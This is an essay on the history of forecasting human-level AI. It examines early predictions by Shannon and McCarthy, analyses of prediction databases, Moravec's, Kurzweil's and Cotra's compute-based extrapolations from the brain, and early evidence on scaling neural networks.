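Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a forecast about neural networks in 1963. He noted that simulated networks had at most a few thousand neurons, while the brain was then estimated to have about ten billion, and that nobody would know how to connect ten billion even if they had them. He called this research important in the long run but, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology, expected little that was spectacular "within the next decade or two". He was right about both decades. In 1961 he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine in which no single component has an easily described function, which is true of most hidden units in a neural network. Shannon too saw the obstacle as theoretical,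 and thought that if someone overcame it soon, the hardware would probably be ready.

John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who told the 1961 panel that he was no expert on computers, also doubted the optimists. After listening to McCarthy and Minsky, he said he was "not at all converted". When Minsky bet that computers would read print and handwriting faster than people, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed Simon and Minsky himself if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to them, but that after more than 40 hours he would have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't read Dreyfus without knowing what happened over the next fifty years, and this hindsight also affects his guess about the 40 hours.

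McCarthy, who helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, seems to have begun as an optimist. Moravec reports that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a journalist that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs: "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He said it would take "five to 500 years". This range is usable as a forecast, although people quote it as a joke about ignorance. If the wait was as likely to be 5 to 50 years as 50 to 500, the odds of success by 2027 were even.

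McCarthy held for the rest of his career that human-level intelligence needed new ideas. McCarthy (1978), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for an encyclopedia, described computers more intelligent than people as the ultimate goal and added that "we are far from it today". McCarthy (1985) called understanding common sense the field's key problem. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that most researchers thought human-level intelligence needed fundamental new ideas, so nobody could predict when it would arrive. He himself thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

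No one can rule out McCarthy's view that the computers of 1977 were fast enough for machine intelligence, because somebody may yet find a method that needs far less computation. But the method that worked needed far more. Even at its peak speed of about 160 million arithmetic operations a second, the Cray-1, one of the fastest computers of 1977, would have taken roughly a century to train AlexNet. Whenever a computer needed a great deal of calculation to match people, McCarthy took it as proof that the programmers didn't understand the mechanisms of the task, which made it hard for him to learn from successes like AlexNet. He thought chess programs had substituted computation for understanding, and that the weakness of programs at the board game Go showed that an intellectual mechanism was missing. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built on large neural networks, beat one of the world's best Go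 players. On McCarthy's reasoning, a graph of computing power was almost irrelevant to predicting when machine intelligence would arrive.

### Ninety-five predictions

Famous forecasts are a poor sample, so several researchers have tried to collect the rest. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database that two researchers had compiled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It held 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for AI at about human level. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year with a 50 per cent probability if the forecaster gave one. If a forecaster dated only partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

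The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven fell after 2100. But 34 of the 95 forecasts clustered between 16 and 25 years after the forecast was made. A sceptic would say that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check it during the forecaster's career.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which the magazine editor Kevin Kelly formulated in 2007. It holds that forecasters expect AI towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. A later check in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also found little support for the law. If people chose dates to suit their own lifespans, younger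 forecasters would predict much longer waits than older ones, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

The study's most quotable result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each forecaster had reached the date, and one of these, headed "expert authority", marked 62 predictions, the same number that the study attributed to experts. The label covered experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. An expert who used a model or an argument was counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec, Schmidhuber, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016),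 in a post of the same title, accepted the correction, blamed a misunderstanding of the data, and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then repeated the comparison using AI Impacts' classification of the forecasters. It separates people working directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, from other AI researchers.

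| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they clearly differ. People who worked on general intelligence or wrote about the future expected AI soonest. They may have known more, or people who expect AI soon may be drawn to such work. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

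AI Impacts also cleaned up the database. Armstrong and Sotala had counted the summary results of some large surveys as single predictions, giving dozens of people the same weight as one. AI Impacts removed these, along with duplicates, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years and entries that weren't about general AI. It added a few missing forecasts, which brought the total to 65. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, while the mean moved from 2040 to 2046. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 into groups and found that about 70 per cent came from three: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s (18), and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). He lists another 29 as "other", but that makes 75 in total, so the figure should presumably be 19. The five forecasts from the earliest AI scientists are the collection's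 only record of the founders' optimism.

### Were the forecasters always too optimistic?

The famous early forecasts were optimistic. AI Impacts found that the median prediction in its collection put AI 30 years away, while all six predictions from before 1980 put it less than 30 years away. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the probability of all six falling below the median would be one in 2⁶, or 1.6 per cent.

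But a much larger sample from the same period looks different. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Only 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent said more than 50. Nearly three-quarters thus correctly thought it wouldn't happen by 1992. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* records the survey's median as 50 years, longer than in most surveys since 2005, though the respondents apparently had no option between 20 and 50.

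People who volunteer a forecast in public are more likely to have something exciting to say. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people, the surveys gave dates about a decade later on average. Journalists and historians then choose the most striking of the public statements. People quote Simon's sentence without the one that follows it, and the *Life* quotation without Minsky's denial. Armstrong and Sotala cite Darrach's *Life* article as an example of the view that AI is just around the corner, and Grace found Darrach, a magazine journalist, listed in their spreadsheet under "expert authority".

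The record also looks one-sided because human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so only forecasts in the database that named too early a date could have failed. Somebody who said "not for 200 years" could not yet be proved wrong. The 15 failed forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala counted were therefore bound to be too optimistic, whether or not the forecasters as a group were.

Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent forecasts probably suffer from the same errors as the failed ones, because the two groups had similar waiting times. AI Impacts objected that this gets the statistics wrong, as a small example shows. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI, one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2010, with no AI, all three forecasts from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. These failures consist of three 10-year forecasts,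 two 20-year forecasts and one 30-year forecast, while the full set has three of each. The failed forecasts therefore have shorter waiting times on average, even though forecasters' habits haven't changed. If failed forecasts in the real data look like the whole set, later forecasters must have differed from earlier ones. But forecasts from before and after 2000 had about the same waiting times when compared directly, so AI Impacts didn't conclude that forecasting had improved.

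The story fits the years after 1973 even less well. Muehlhauser found that few experts still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered how the early promises had turned out. AI boomed again in the 1980s, but this boom was in expert systems, programs that apply a human specialist's rules to a narrow task. One of these was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The phrase "AI winter", which people now use for the collapses that follow such booms, comes from a 1984 panel where senior researchers warned their colleagues against promising too much.

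Simon and Minsky had used clever demonstrations to predict when general intelligence would arrive, and their predictions had failed. A forecaster in the 1990s therefore had good reason to distrust predictions made that way. The failures were much weaker evidence against extrapolating hardware trends, because neither man had done that. A follow-up study, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), concluded that explicit models do better than expert judgement, and a hardware projection is at least an explicit model.

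The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. In all three, the forecaster projected when computing power would match an estimate for the brain. Armstrong and Sotala object that such arguments treat AI as what they call "grind", progress that comes predictably from enough work and money, when it may need insights whose timing nobody can predict. They accept the approach only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is necessary, and they found that many forecasters skipped this step.

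## How did Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil get dates from hardware growth?

Hans Moravec built robots at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University, so he knew from experience how many instructions a computer needs to find an edge in a picture. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he used that knowledge to estimate when affordable computers would be fast enough for human-level intelligence. He also printed the speed and price of each computer in his graph, so anyone can redo the calculation.

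### From the retina to the 2020s

The retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, does part of the work of seeing before any signal reaches the brain. About a million nerve fibres leave it. Each signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image, and Moravec reckoned that the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs do a similar job, and they took about 100 instructions per detection. To keep up with a retina, a computer therefore needs

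1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, for the whole brain.

Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS is for imitating the brain's behaviour, and simulating its cells would take more. The estimate allows 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, and a neuron can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. Moravec assumed that an efficient program could reproduce the combined effect of a thousand or so neurons without tracking each one.

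Because Moravec started from the retina's output, it didn't matter how the cells produced it. When a commentator objected that structures inside neurons might also be computing, Moravec could reply that the comparison already included their contribution. The weak step is scaling from the retina to the rest of the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the researcher Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is an unusually specialised piece of tissue, and that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten or a hundred times too low. He had the direction wrong, because a smaller ratio than Moravec's gives a smaller requirement, of 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg's other estimate, from the number of signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS.

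Moravec defended volume as the better measure. He argued that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximise computation per unit of volume, however many cells that takes. But he described the retina as less than a centimetre square, whereas an adult's covers about 11 square centimetres. At a quarter of a millimetre thick, an adult retina has about one 5,000th of the brain's volume, which lowers the computing requirement to some 5 million MIPS.

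Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine one, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, though only for chess. That was a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Since Deep Blue had roughly equalled Garry Kasparov, the estimate would be right if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which Moravec found plausible. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if the estimate had been 10 billion MIPS, one part in 3,000 might have seemed just as plausible.

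To get a date, Moravec also needed a price. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to pass 100 million within a decade. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to use one to imitate a single human when millions of humans were available. So he asked when $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS. The last computer in his appendix, a 1997 Gateway, gave 119 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million required an increase of about 840,000 times, or 19.7 doublings.

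Moravec wrote that computer performance had doubled every two years after the war and every 18 months in the 1980s, and seemed to be doubling every 12 months by the late 1990s. The table starts from the Gateway and gives the year when $1,000 would buy a computer that matched each estimate of the brain's power.

| Estimate for the brain | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million MIPS (Moravec, 1988) | 2013 | 2022 | 2030 |
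| 100 million MIPS (Moravec, 1998) | 2017 | 2027 | 2036 |
| 10 billion MIPS (Sandberg, 1998) | 2023 | 2036 | 2050 |

Moravec predicted that machines would reach the required computing power in the 2020s, and home computers before 2030. He said this followed from "the present rate", but the rate he had just given for the late 1990s leads to 2017. His date fits the 1980s doubling time of 18 months much better. The estimates of the brain's computing power in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of a thousand, but this moves the date by only ten to twenty years.

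### What did Moravec predict in 1988?

Moravec had been making this argument since the 1970s. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he wrote at Stanford in 1976, begins with the puzzle of why human-level performance seemed as far off as ever after thirty years of enormous improvement in computers. His doctoral supervisor, John McCarthy, thought a 1960s mainframe, running at about 1 MIPS, would be enough for human-level intelligence. Moravec doubted this because of his work with robots. One was a camera on bicycle wheels that moved a metre at a time, stopping for 10 to 15 minutes between moves while a computer processed its images. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese-language article about a recent interview with Moravec, his disagreement with McCarthy was the main reason he wrote for the public.

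Moravec's early dates varied. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he recalls that the version of his essay in the magazine *Analog* "implausibly" called for somebody to spend billions of dollars on hardware for perhaps a single humanlike machine. In later versions he predicted human competence in twenty years, on computers costing millions. In an early essay on space colonisation, he instead compared technology with evolution. Nature took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to worms, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach people. Technology had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, so by analogy he expected truly smart machines by 2010.

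In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) made the calculation more carefully. He kept his earlier estimate of a billion operations a second for the retina, but scaled it up by number of neurons instead of by volume, and got 10 trillion operations a second (10 teraops) for the brain. In *The Universal Robot*, a 1991 essay, he equated the retina with one Cray-2, then among the world's fastest supercomputers, and the brain with ten thousand of them. To project the cost, he spent months in libraries working out how much calculation a dollar had bought over the previous century, from clerks with pencil and paper through mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes to silicon chips.

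People still disagree about what date Moravec gave. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, an imaginary Moravec of 1988 promises strong AI (machines with general intelligence like ours) in 2010, which would make the forecast a plain failure. Readers objected that the year comes from a sentence about hardware. Moravec wrote that, if the rate of improvement continued, 10 teraops would be available in "a $10 million supercomputer before 2010" and "a $1,000 personal computer by 2030". In the book's discussion, he promises human equivalence in 40 years, or about 2028.

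The later date is the better reading because Moravec tied human equivalence to cheap machines, and his later recollections support it. In the 1998 preface he describes the book's forecast as humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers in forty years. His 2004 account, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, has the $10,000 computer arriving in "about 2020 or 2030". Yudkowsky's reading still has some merit. If intelligence needed only hardware, a laboratory with $10 million could have had it in 2010, and Moravec's sentence doesn't explain why it should wait twenty years for the price to fall. For this reason, one defender of Moravec reads him as expecting AI to transform the world somewhere between 2010 and 2030.

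The different prices are more consistent than they look. A fall from $10 million to $1,000 over twenty years means the price halves every 18 months. At that rate, a machine that costs $1,000 in 2030 costs $10,000 in 2025, which is within the range Moravec remembered.

After 1988, Moravec gave later dates for robots with human-level intelligence than for the hardware they needed. Platt (1995) reported in *Superhumanism*, a *Wired* profile, that Moravec expected such robots by 2040, and Moravec kept that date in his 1999 *Scientific American* article, *Rise of the Robots*. He expected the hardware in the 2020s, which left a decade or more for development, so by then he was treating computing power as necessary but not quite sufficient.

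### How his claims turned out

The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec predicted. In 2003, seven years before his deadline, Virginia Tech built a supercomputer from 1,100 Apple desktop computers. It ran at about 10 trillion operations a second and cost about $5 million, half the price he had predicted. The RTX 3080 graphics card met his target for personal computers in 2020, ten years early, with 30 trillion operations a second for $699. That is 43 trillion operations a second per $1,000, a little under half of the 100 trillion required by the stricter 1998 standard. The card did exceed 100 trillion when using the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use.

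But Moravec didn't have a machine like a graphics card in mind. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who commented on the 1998 paper, told him he was assuming that the cheap computer would be a general-purpose one, and suggested adding reprogrammable chips for special tasks. Moravec conceded that graphics hardware was a good example of such chips. He thought their advantage might be brief, because ordinary processors were already taking over the work of modem chips, but for neural networks the advantage lasted.

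Moravec was right that learning would replace hand-coding. He observed that at 1 MIPS the best vision programs were finely crafted by hand, because they had no computing power to spare. At 100 MIPS a program could weigh many hypotheses with many adjustable parameters, and learning set these parameters better than an overworked programmer could. Software that read printed text had already changed in this way. At 10 MIPS it used hand-built detectors for the parts of letters, and once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser developed at Carnegie Mellon, had likewise learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers.

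Moravec also wrote that machines, unlike animals, could copy what others had learned. Big computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, would process the training data, and the makers would then copy the results into huge numbers of robots. Language models are also trained on large computers and then copied, and even his ratio was about right for GPT-3. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take a single computer at Moravec's brain-equivalent speed about a century and his factory computer about five weeks. Once trained, GPT-3 needs roughly 350 billion operations for each word or piece of a word, so the brain-equivalent computer could produce nearly 300 words or pieces of words a second.

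His forecasts about robots did worse. He rated the robots of 1998 as the mental equals of insects, expected them to match lizards by 2010, and planned later stages for mouse, monkey and human abilities. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computing power was slowly flooding. Arithmetic was already underwater, chess and theorem-proving were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks that would flood last. Computers learned to converse earlier than this order implied. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, Gwern (2026) asks him about language models that "write, code, and reason well" while robotics stays confined to the factory. Huxiu reports that Moravec's own robot vacuum cleaner is the latest of several his household has owned, and the first to do what he had expected of such machines in the 1980s.

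Moravec was also wrong about the method. In a 1998 reply to Sandberg, he said that systems more specialised for their situation than neural networks "seem to be much superior for robots". He argued that brains had to use masses of slow components, while robots had fast serial processors. He expected an advanced mind to consist of human-designed modules, each programmed to provide a particular ability or forbid a particular kind of behaviour. Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks down the corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec didn't take them seriously.

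In April 2026 Moravec gave his first interview in many years, to a journalist from *New York* magazine. According to Huxiu's account, he says AI is broadly on track and won't take much longer. *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial* (Handley, 2026) reports him saying that progress is even faster than he expected. He admitted he was surprised that Hinton's approach could produce something like ChatGPT. Neural networks had looked to him like a cargo cult, in which people build a bamboo control tower and expect aeroplanes to land. Nobody understood the brain well enough to copy it, and he saw no reason why a crude imitation should work. Huxiu notes that other people had used much the same argument against Moravec.

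Moravec, who extrapolated hardware most carefully, foresaw cheap computing, learned programs and central training, but he rejected the claim that neural networks would be the method. Someone who adopted his whole outlook in 1998 would have had a fairly good date for machine intelligence and no reason to invest in neural networks.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave a date with much less calculation. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He based this largely on the steady improvement of hardware. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

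Vinge drew his sense of how much hardware was needed from a 1992 workshop. A few participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, and that computers might therefore fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought that in that case the singularity might never come, rather than just come later, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware growth would level off.

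The inventor Ray Kurzweil offered the widest range in his first book on the subject. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, the usual name for a test based on Turing's imitation game, between 2020 and 2070. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he narrowed this to 2029 and gave a full hardware calculation. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection:

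10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing speed was 200 times Moravec's. He started from chips specialised for neural networks. In 1997, $2,000 worth of these could do about 2 billion connection calculations a second. He expected the speed available at that price to double every year, so it would reach the brain's level in 2020, after 23 doublings.

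By that test, Kurzweil's hardware forecast failed. The graphics card of 2020 fell short by a factor of several hundred, because price-performance had not doubled every year. Yet 2029 now looks like a good date for a machine to pass the Turing test, and if anything a late one. Kurzweil overestimated both the computing power required, which made his date later, and the growth rate of price-performance, which made it earlier.

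Kurzweil knew that hardware would not be enough, and he expected much of the software to come from studying the brain with scanners whose resolution was also improving exponentially. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ calculations a second and kept 2029 as his date for human-level machine intelligence. He set the singularity at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created each year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence of his day. Deep learning didn't need detailed brain scans, so Kurzweil's account of how it would happen was also doubtful, even though his date was plausible.

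Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, forecast the arrival of human-level AI as a probability distribution. On his blog around that time, he gave a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. In 2011 he gave a 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. He still gave even odds of it arriving by 2028 in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

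Legg read Kurzweil around the turn of the century and accepted that computing power would keep growing exponentially for decades. He expected digital data to grow too, so algorithms that could use huge amounts of both would become increasingly valuable, and people would have a strong incentive to invent them. He thought that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a system on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would open the way to general intelligence. Unlike Moravec's brain comparison, this argument explains why the data, money and methods should arrive at about the same time as the hardware. It doesn't identify the method, but it suggests that the successful one would be able to use huge amounts of data and computing power.

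These forecasts are not independent evidence for the 2020s, because Vinge knew Moravec's estimate, Kurzweil's graphs drew heavily on Moravec's, and Legg started from Kurzweil. Their dates hardly moved later over time, unlike those in the founders' failed forecasts. Good had postponed his date, while Kurzweil and Legg each kept theirs for more than a decade.

### Whose computer sets the pace?

Moravec attributed AI's slow progress to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. The field had used the improvement to give more people cheaper machines, as researchers moved from shared mainframes costing millions of dollars to workstations costing $10,000. After 1990 prices could fall no further, and the power available to each program began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS in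 1994 and 500 in 1998. By then robots were driving across country and programs were transcribing speech. If he was right, the decades of disappointment were not evidence against machine intelligence, because AI programs had only just begun to get more computing power.

The economist Robin Hanson, one of the first commentators on the paper, asked Moravec whose computer was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, Hanson argued, a funding agency could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the largest computer that any AI researcher had, Moravec needed figures for those machines, but he had given figures for ordinary ones.

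Moravec answered that AI had never had the money for real supercomputers, and that the cheaper substitutes had disappointed. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 MIPS from his desktop workstation, because the processors spent so long passing data to one another. He then tested Hanson's proposal with a simple model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, a researcher costs as much per year as a computer does, and the price of computing halves annually. The researchers reach 100 million MIPS each in year 20. Dismissing seven-eighths of them and spending the savings on hardware moves the date up to year 17. Keeping only ten, each with a $10 million computer, moves it up to year 14.

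Concentrating the whole field's budget on ten people thus gains only six years, and Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries. He thought AI needed a great deal of trial and error, and that lucky discoveries depend on making enough attempts. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without a formula relating the number of successful trials to the number of researchers and the power of their machines, but neither man had the data to supply one.

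Hanson and Moravec both had a point. Since about 2010 the compute in the largest training runs has grown much faster than price-performance, because companies concentrated enormous sums on a few projects, as Hanson had suggested. Moravec had preferred the exponential gains from waiting to the "merely linear increases bought by money", and said he was happy to work patiently towards AI in about 2020. But he also mentioned that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase its researchers' computing power. Microsoft later built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

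Hanson's other objection was to the premise that more computing power produces more ability. Moravec's examples were chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the bottleneck there, and had chosen problems where they thought the bottleneck was knowledge. Hanson asked why their fields should follow the same curve. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious, and needs both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson pointed out that this was a partial concession, since faster processors would not collect the knowledge by themselves. Moravec answered that other bottlenecks might appear in extreme cases, but that under current conditions computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

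The physicist Włodzisław Duch made a related complaint, writing that speed was necessary but a machine also needed the right structure. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had advertised how many logical inferences its computers would make per second, but the project had achieved little. Moravec replied that scale mattered more than most AI researchers thought. Nobody expects human intelligence from a mouse, whose brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a human's, and he estimated that computers had been a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain. That is a good reason to expect AI to fail on such weak hardware, but it doesn't show that powerful enough hardware would make it succeed.

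Chess was the best record Moravec had of computing power turning into ability, and the gain from each doubling was modest. Over forty years, the number of lines of play that chess programs could examine grew ten-million-fold, or about 23 doublings, while their rating rose from about 800 to over 2,700. That is some 80 points per doubling, even if hardware gets the credit for gains that came from better programming. Speed had grown exponentially, while ratings had risen steadily and roughly linearly. A forecaster could extend that line, and for chess this gave the right decade. Nobody had a comparable line for understanding language, and Moravec's paper contained no graph of how a learning program improved as its size increased.

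### Can the brain date a machine?

In his 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky went beyond the dispute about 2010 and argued that comparisons with the brain can't predict when a new technology will arrive, because machines and brains use their resources differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect it once a computer reached the brain's number of operations. How much computation a machine needs depends on what its designers know, and it may be vastly more than the brain uses if their methods are poor, or much less if they are very good.

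Computation is closer to the task than electric power is, however. Moravec had compared programs with nerve tissue that did the same job, detecting edges and movements in an image, so for vision he had a measured conversion rate between the two. But he had measured it for one small task, using the hand-written programs of his day, and he applied it to everything else that brains do. The brain shows that a certain amount of computation can be enough to *run* a mind, but it is a much weaker guide to how much computation a designer needs to *find* one, which determines the date.

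Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had tried to fill this gap in a long draft report of 2020, which was Yudkowsky's main target. She began with work by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not enough to match the brain and treated anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as plausible. Both of Moravec's figures, 10¹³ and 10¹⁴, lie in that range. Cotra then estimated the compute for *training* a transformative system, one that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She did this in several ways:

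- At the low end, she counted the operations a brain performs while a person grows up, roughly 10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴.
- At the high end, she counted those of all the nervous systems in the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹.
- In between, she took a network about as powerful as a brain and estimated its training cost from the way existing networks need more data as they grow.

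She gave each answer a weight, projected hardware prices, budgets and improvements in algorithms, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Her lowest and highest figures differ by 17 powers of ten, or 56 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that is 85 years of hardware growth, so the date depends heavily on how she weighted the methods. Yudkowsky thought the exercise repeated Moravec's mistake with more elaborate arithmetic, and expected AI sooner than 2050. Whether *Mind Children* predicted AI in 2010 or about 2028 therefore mattered to the argument, because the earlier date would count against the whole approach and the later one would be the best example in its favor.

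A hardware forecast depends heavily on whether it counts the computation needed to run a system or to train it. At Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in its first thirty years. GPT-3 used three times as many in training and could not do most of what a thirty-year-old can. To calculate in advance how much computation training would take, a forecaster in the 1990s would have needed to know how quickly networks improve with more units and examples, which people could already measure on the computers they had.

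## What did 1980s and 1990s experiments show about larger neural networks?

To extrapolate the performance of neural networks, a forecaster needs a graph of error against the number of units, examples or operations. Frank Rosenblatt published an early version in *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton* (1958). He calculated how often a perceptron should tell squares from circles as it saw more of each, and drew separate curves for machines of three sizes.

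A perceptron's light sensors connect at random to "association units". In this case, half the units push the machine towards answering "square" and half towards "circle". Each time it is shown a shape, the active units on the side of the right answer gain the most strength. With 100 units on each side, and 100 squares and 100 circles for practice, Rosenblatt's theory gave a 92 per cent chance of a correct answer on a shape the perceptron had already been shown and 85 per cent on a new one. With unlimited practice, both probabilities converged on 88.7 per cent. More practice could therefore not bring the error rate on new shapes below 11.3 per cent, but a larger perceptron could. Rosenblatt wrote that accuracy approached 100 per cent as the number of units grew, and that simulations had confirmed the theory's main predictions.

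So 54 years before AlexNet, a reader could already find the idea that a network of a given size has a minimum error and that a larger network has a lower minimum. But Rosenblatt's curves were for squares and circles. He also suggested that perceptrons might obey spoken commands and, when connected to an ordinary computer, translate speech, but he had no curves for those tasks.

Rosenblatt also saw how much computing a larger network would need. In a perceptron all the units would act at once, while a computer simulating one had to work through every unit and connection in turn. "No digital computer", he wrote, could approach the perceptron in speed. He ran his simulations on an IBM 704, which cost $2 million and did 12,000 multiplications a second, according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). At one multiplication per connection, a network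 with a million connections would have needed nearly a minute and a half for each image. AlexNet, which uses a billion multiplications per image, would have needed 23 hours. His solution was to build the network as a physical machine. He thought that before it could be useful, the cost of an association unit had to fall to a few hundredths of its cost with conventional components, which is only about five halvings.

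### The hardware gap in 1988

Thirty years later the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) commissioned a five-month study to help it decide whether to fund neural networks again. Bernard Widrow of Stanford led the study, and its panels heard roughly 250 presentations. The physicist Richard Feynman gave the panels three questions to ask: what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew that, and how well other techniques did the same job.

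MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) rated computers by how many connections they could process per second, counting each connection as one multiplication and one addition. A personal computer could process 25,000, a Sun workstation 250,000 and a Cray supercomputer 50 million. The study estimated that the available tools could process roughly 10 million. It rated a fly at a billion and a human at 10¹⁶.

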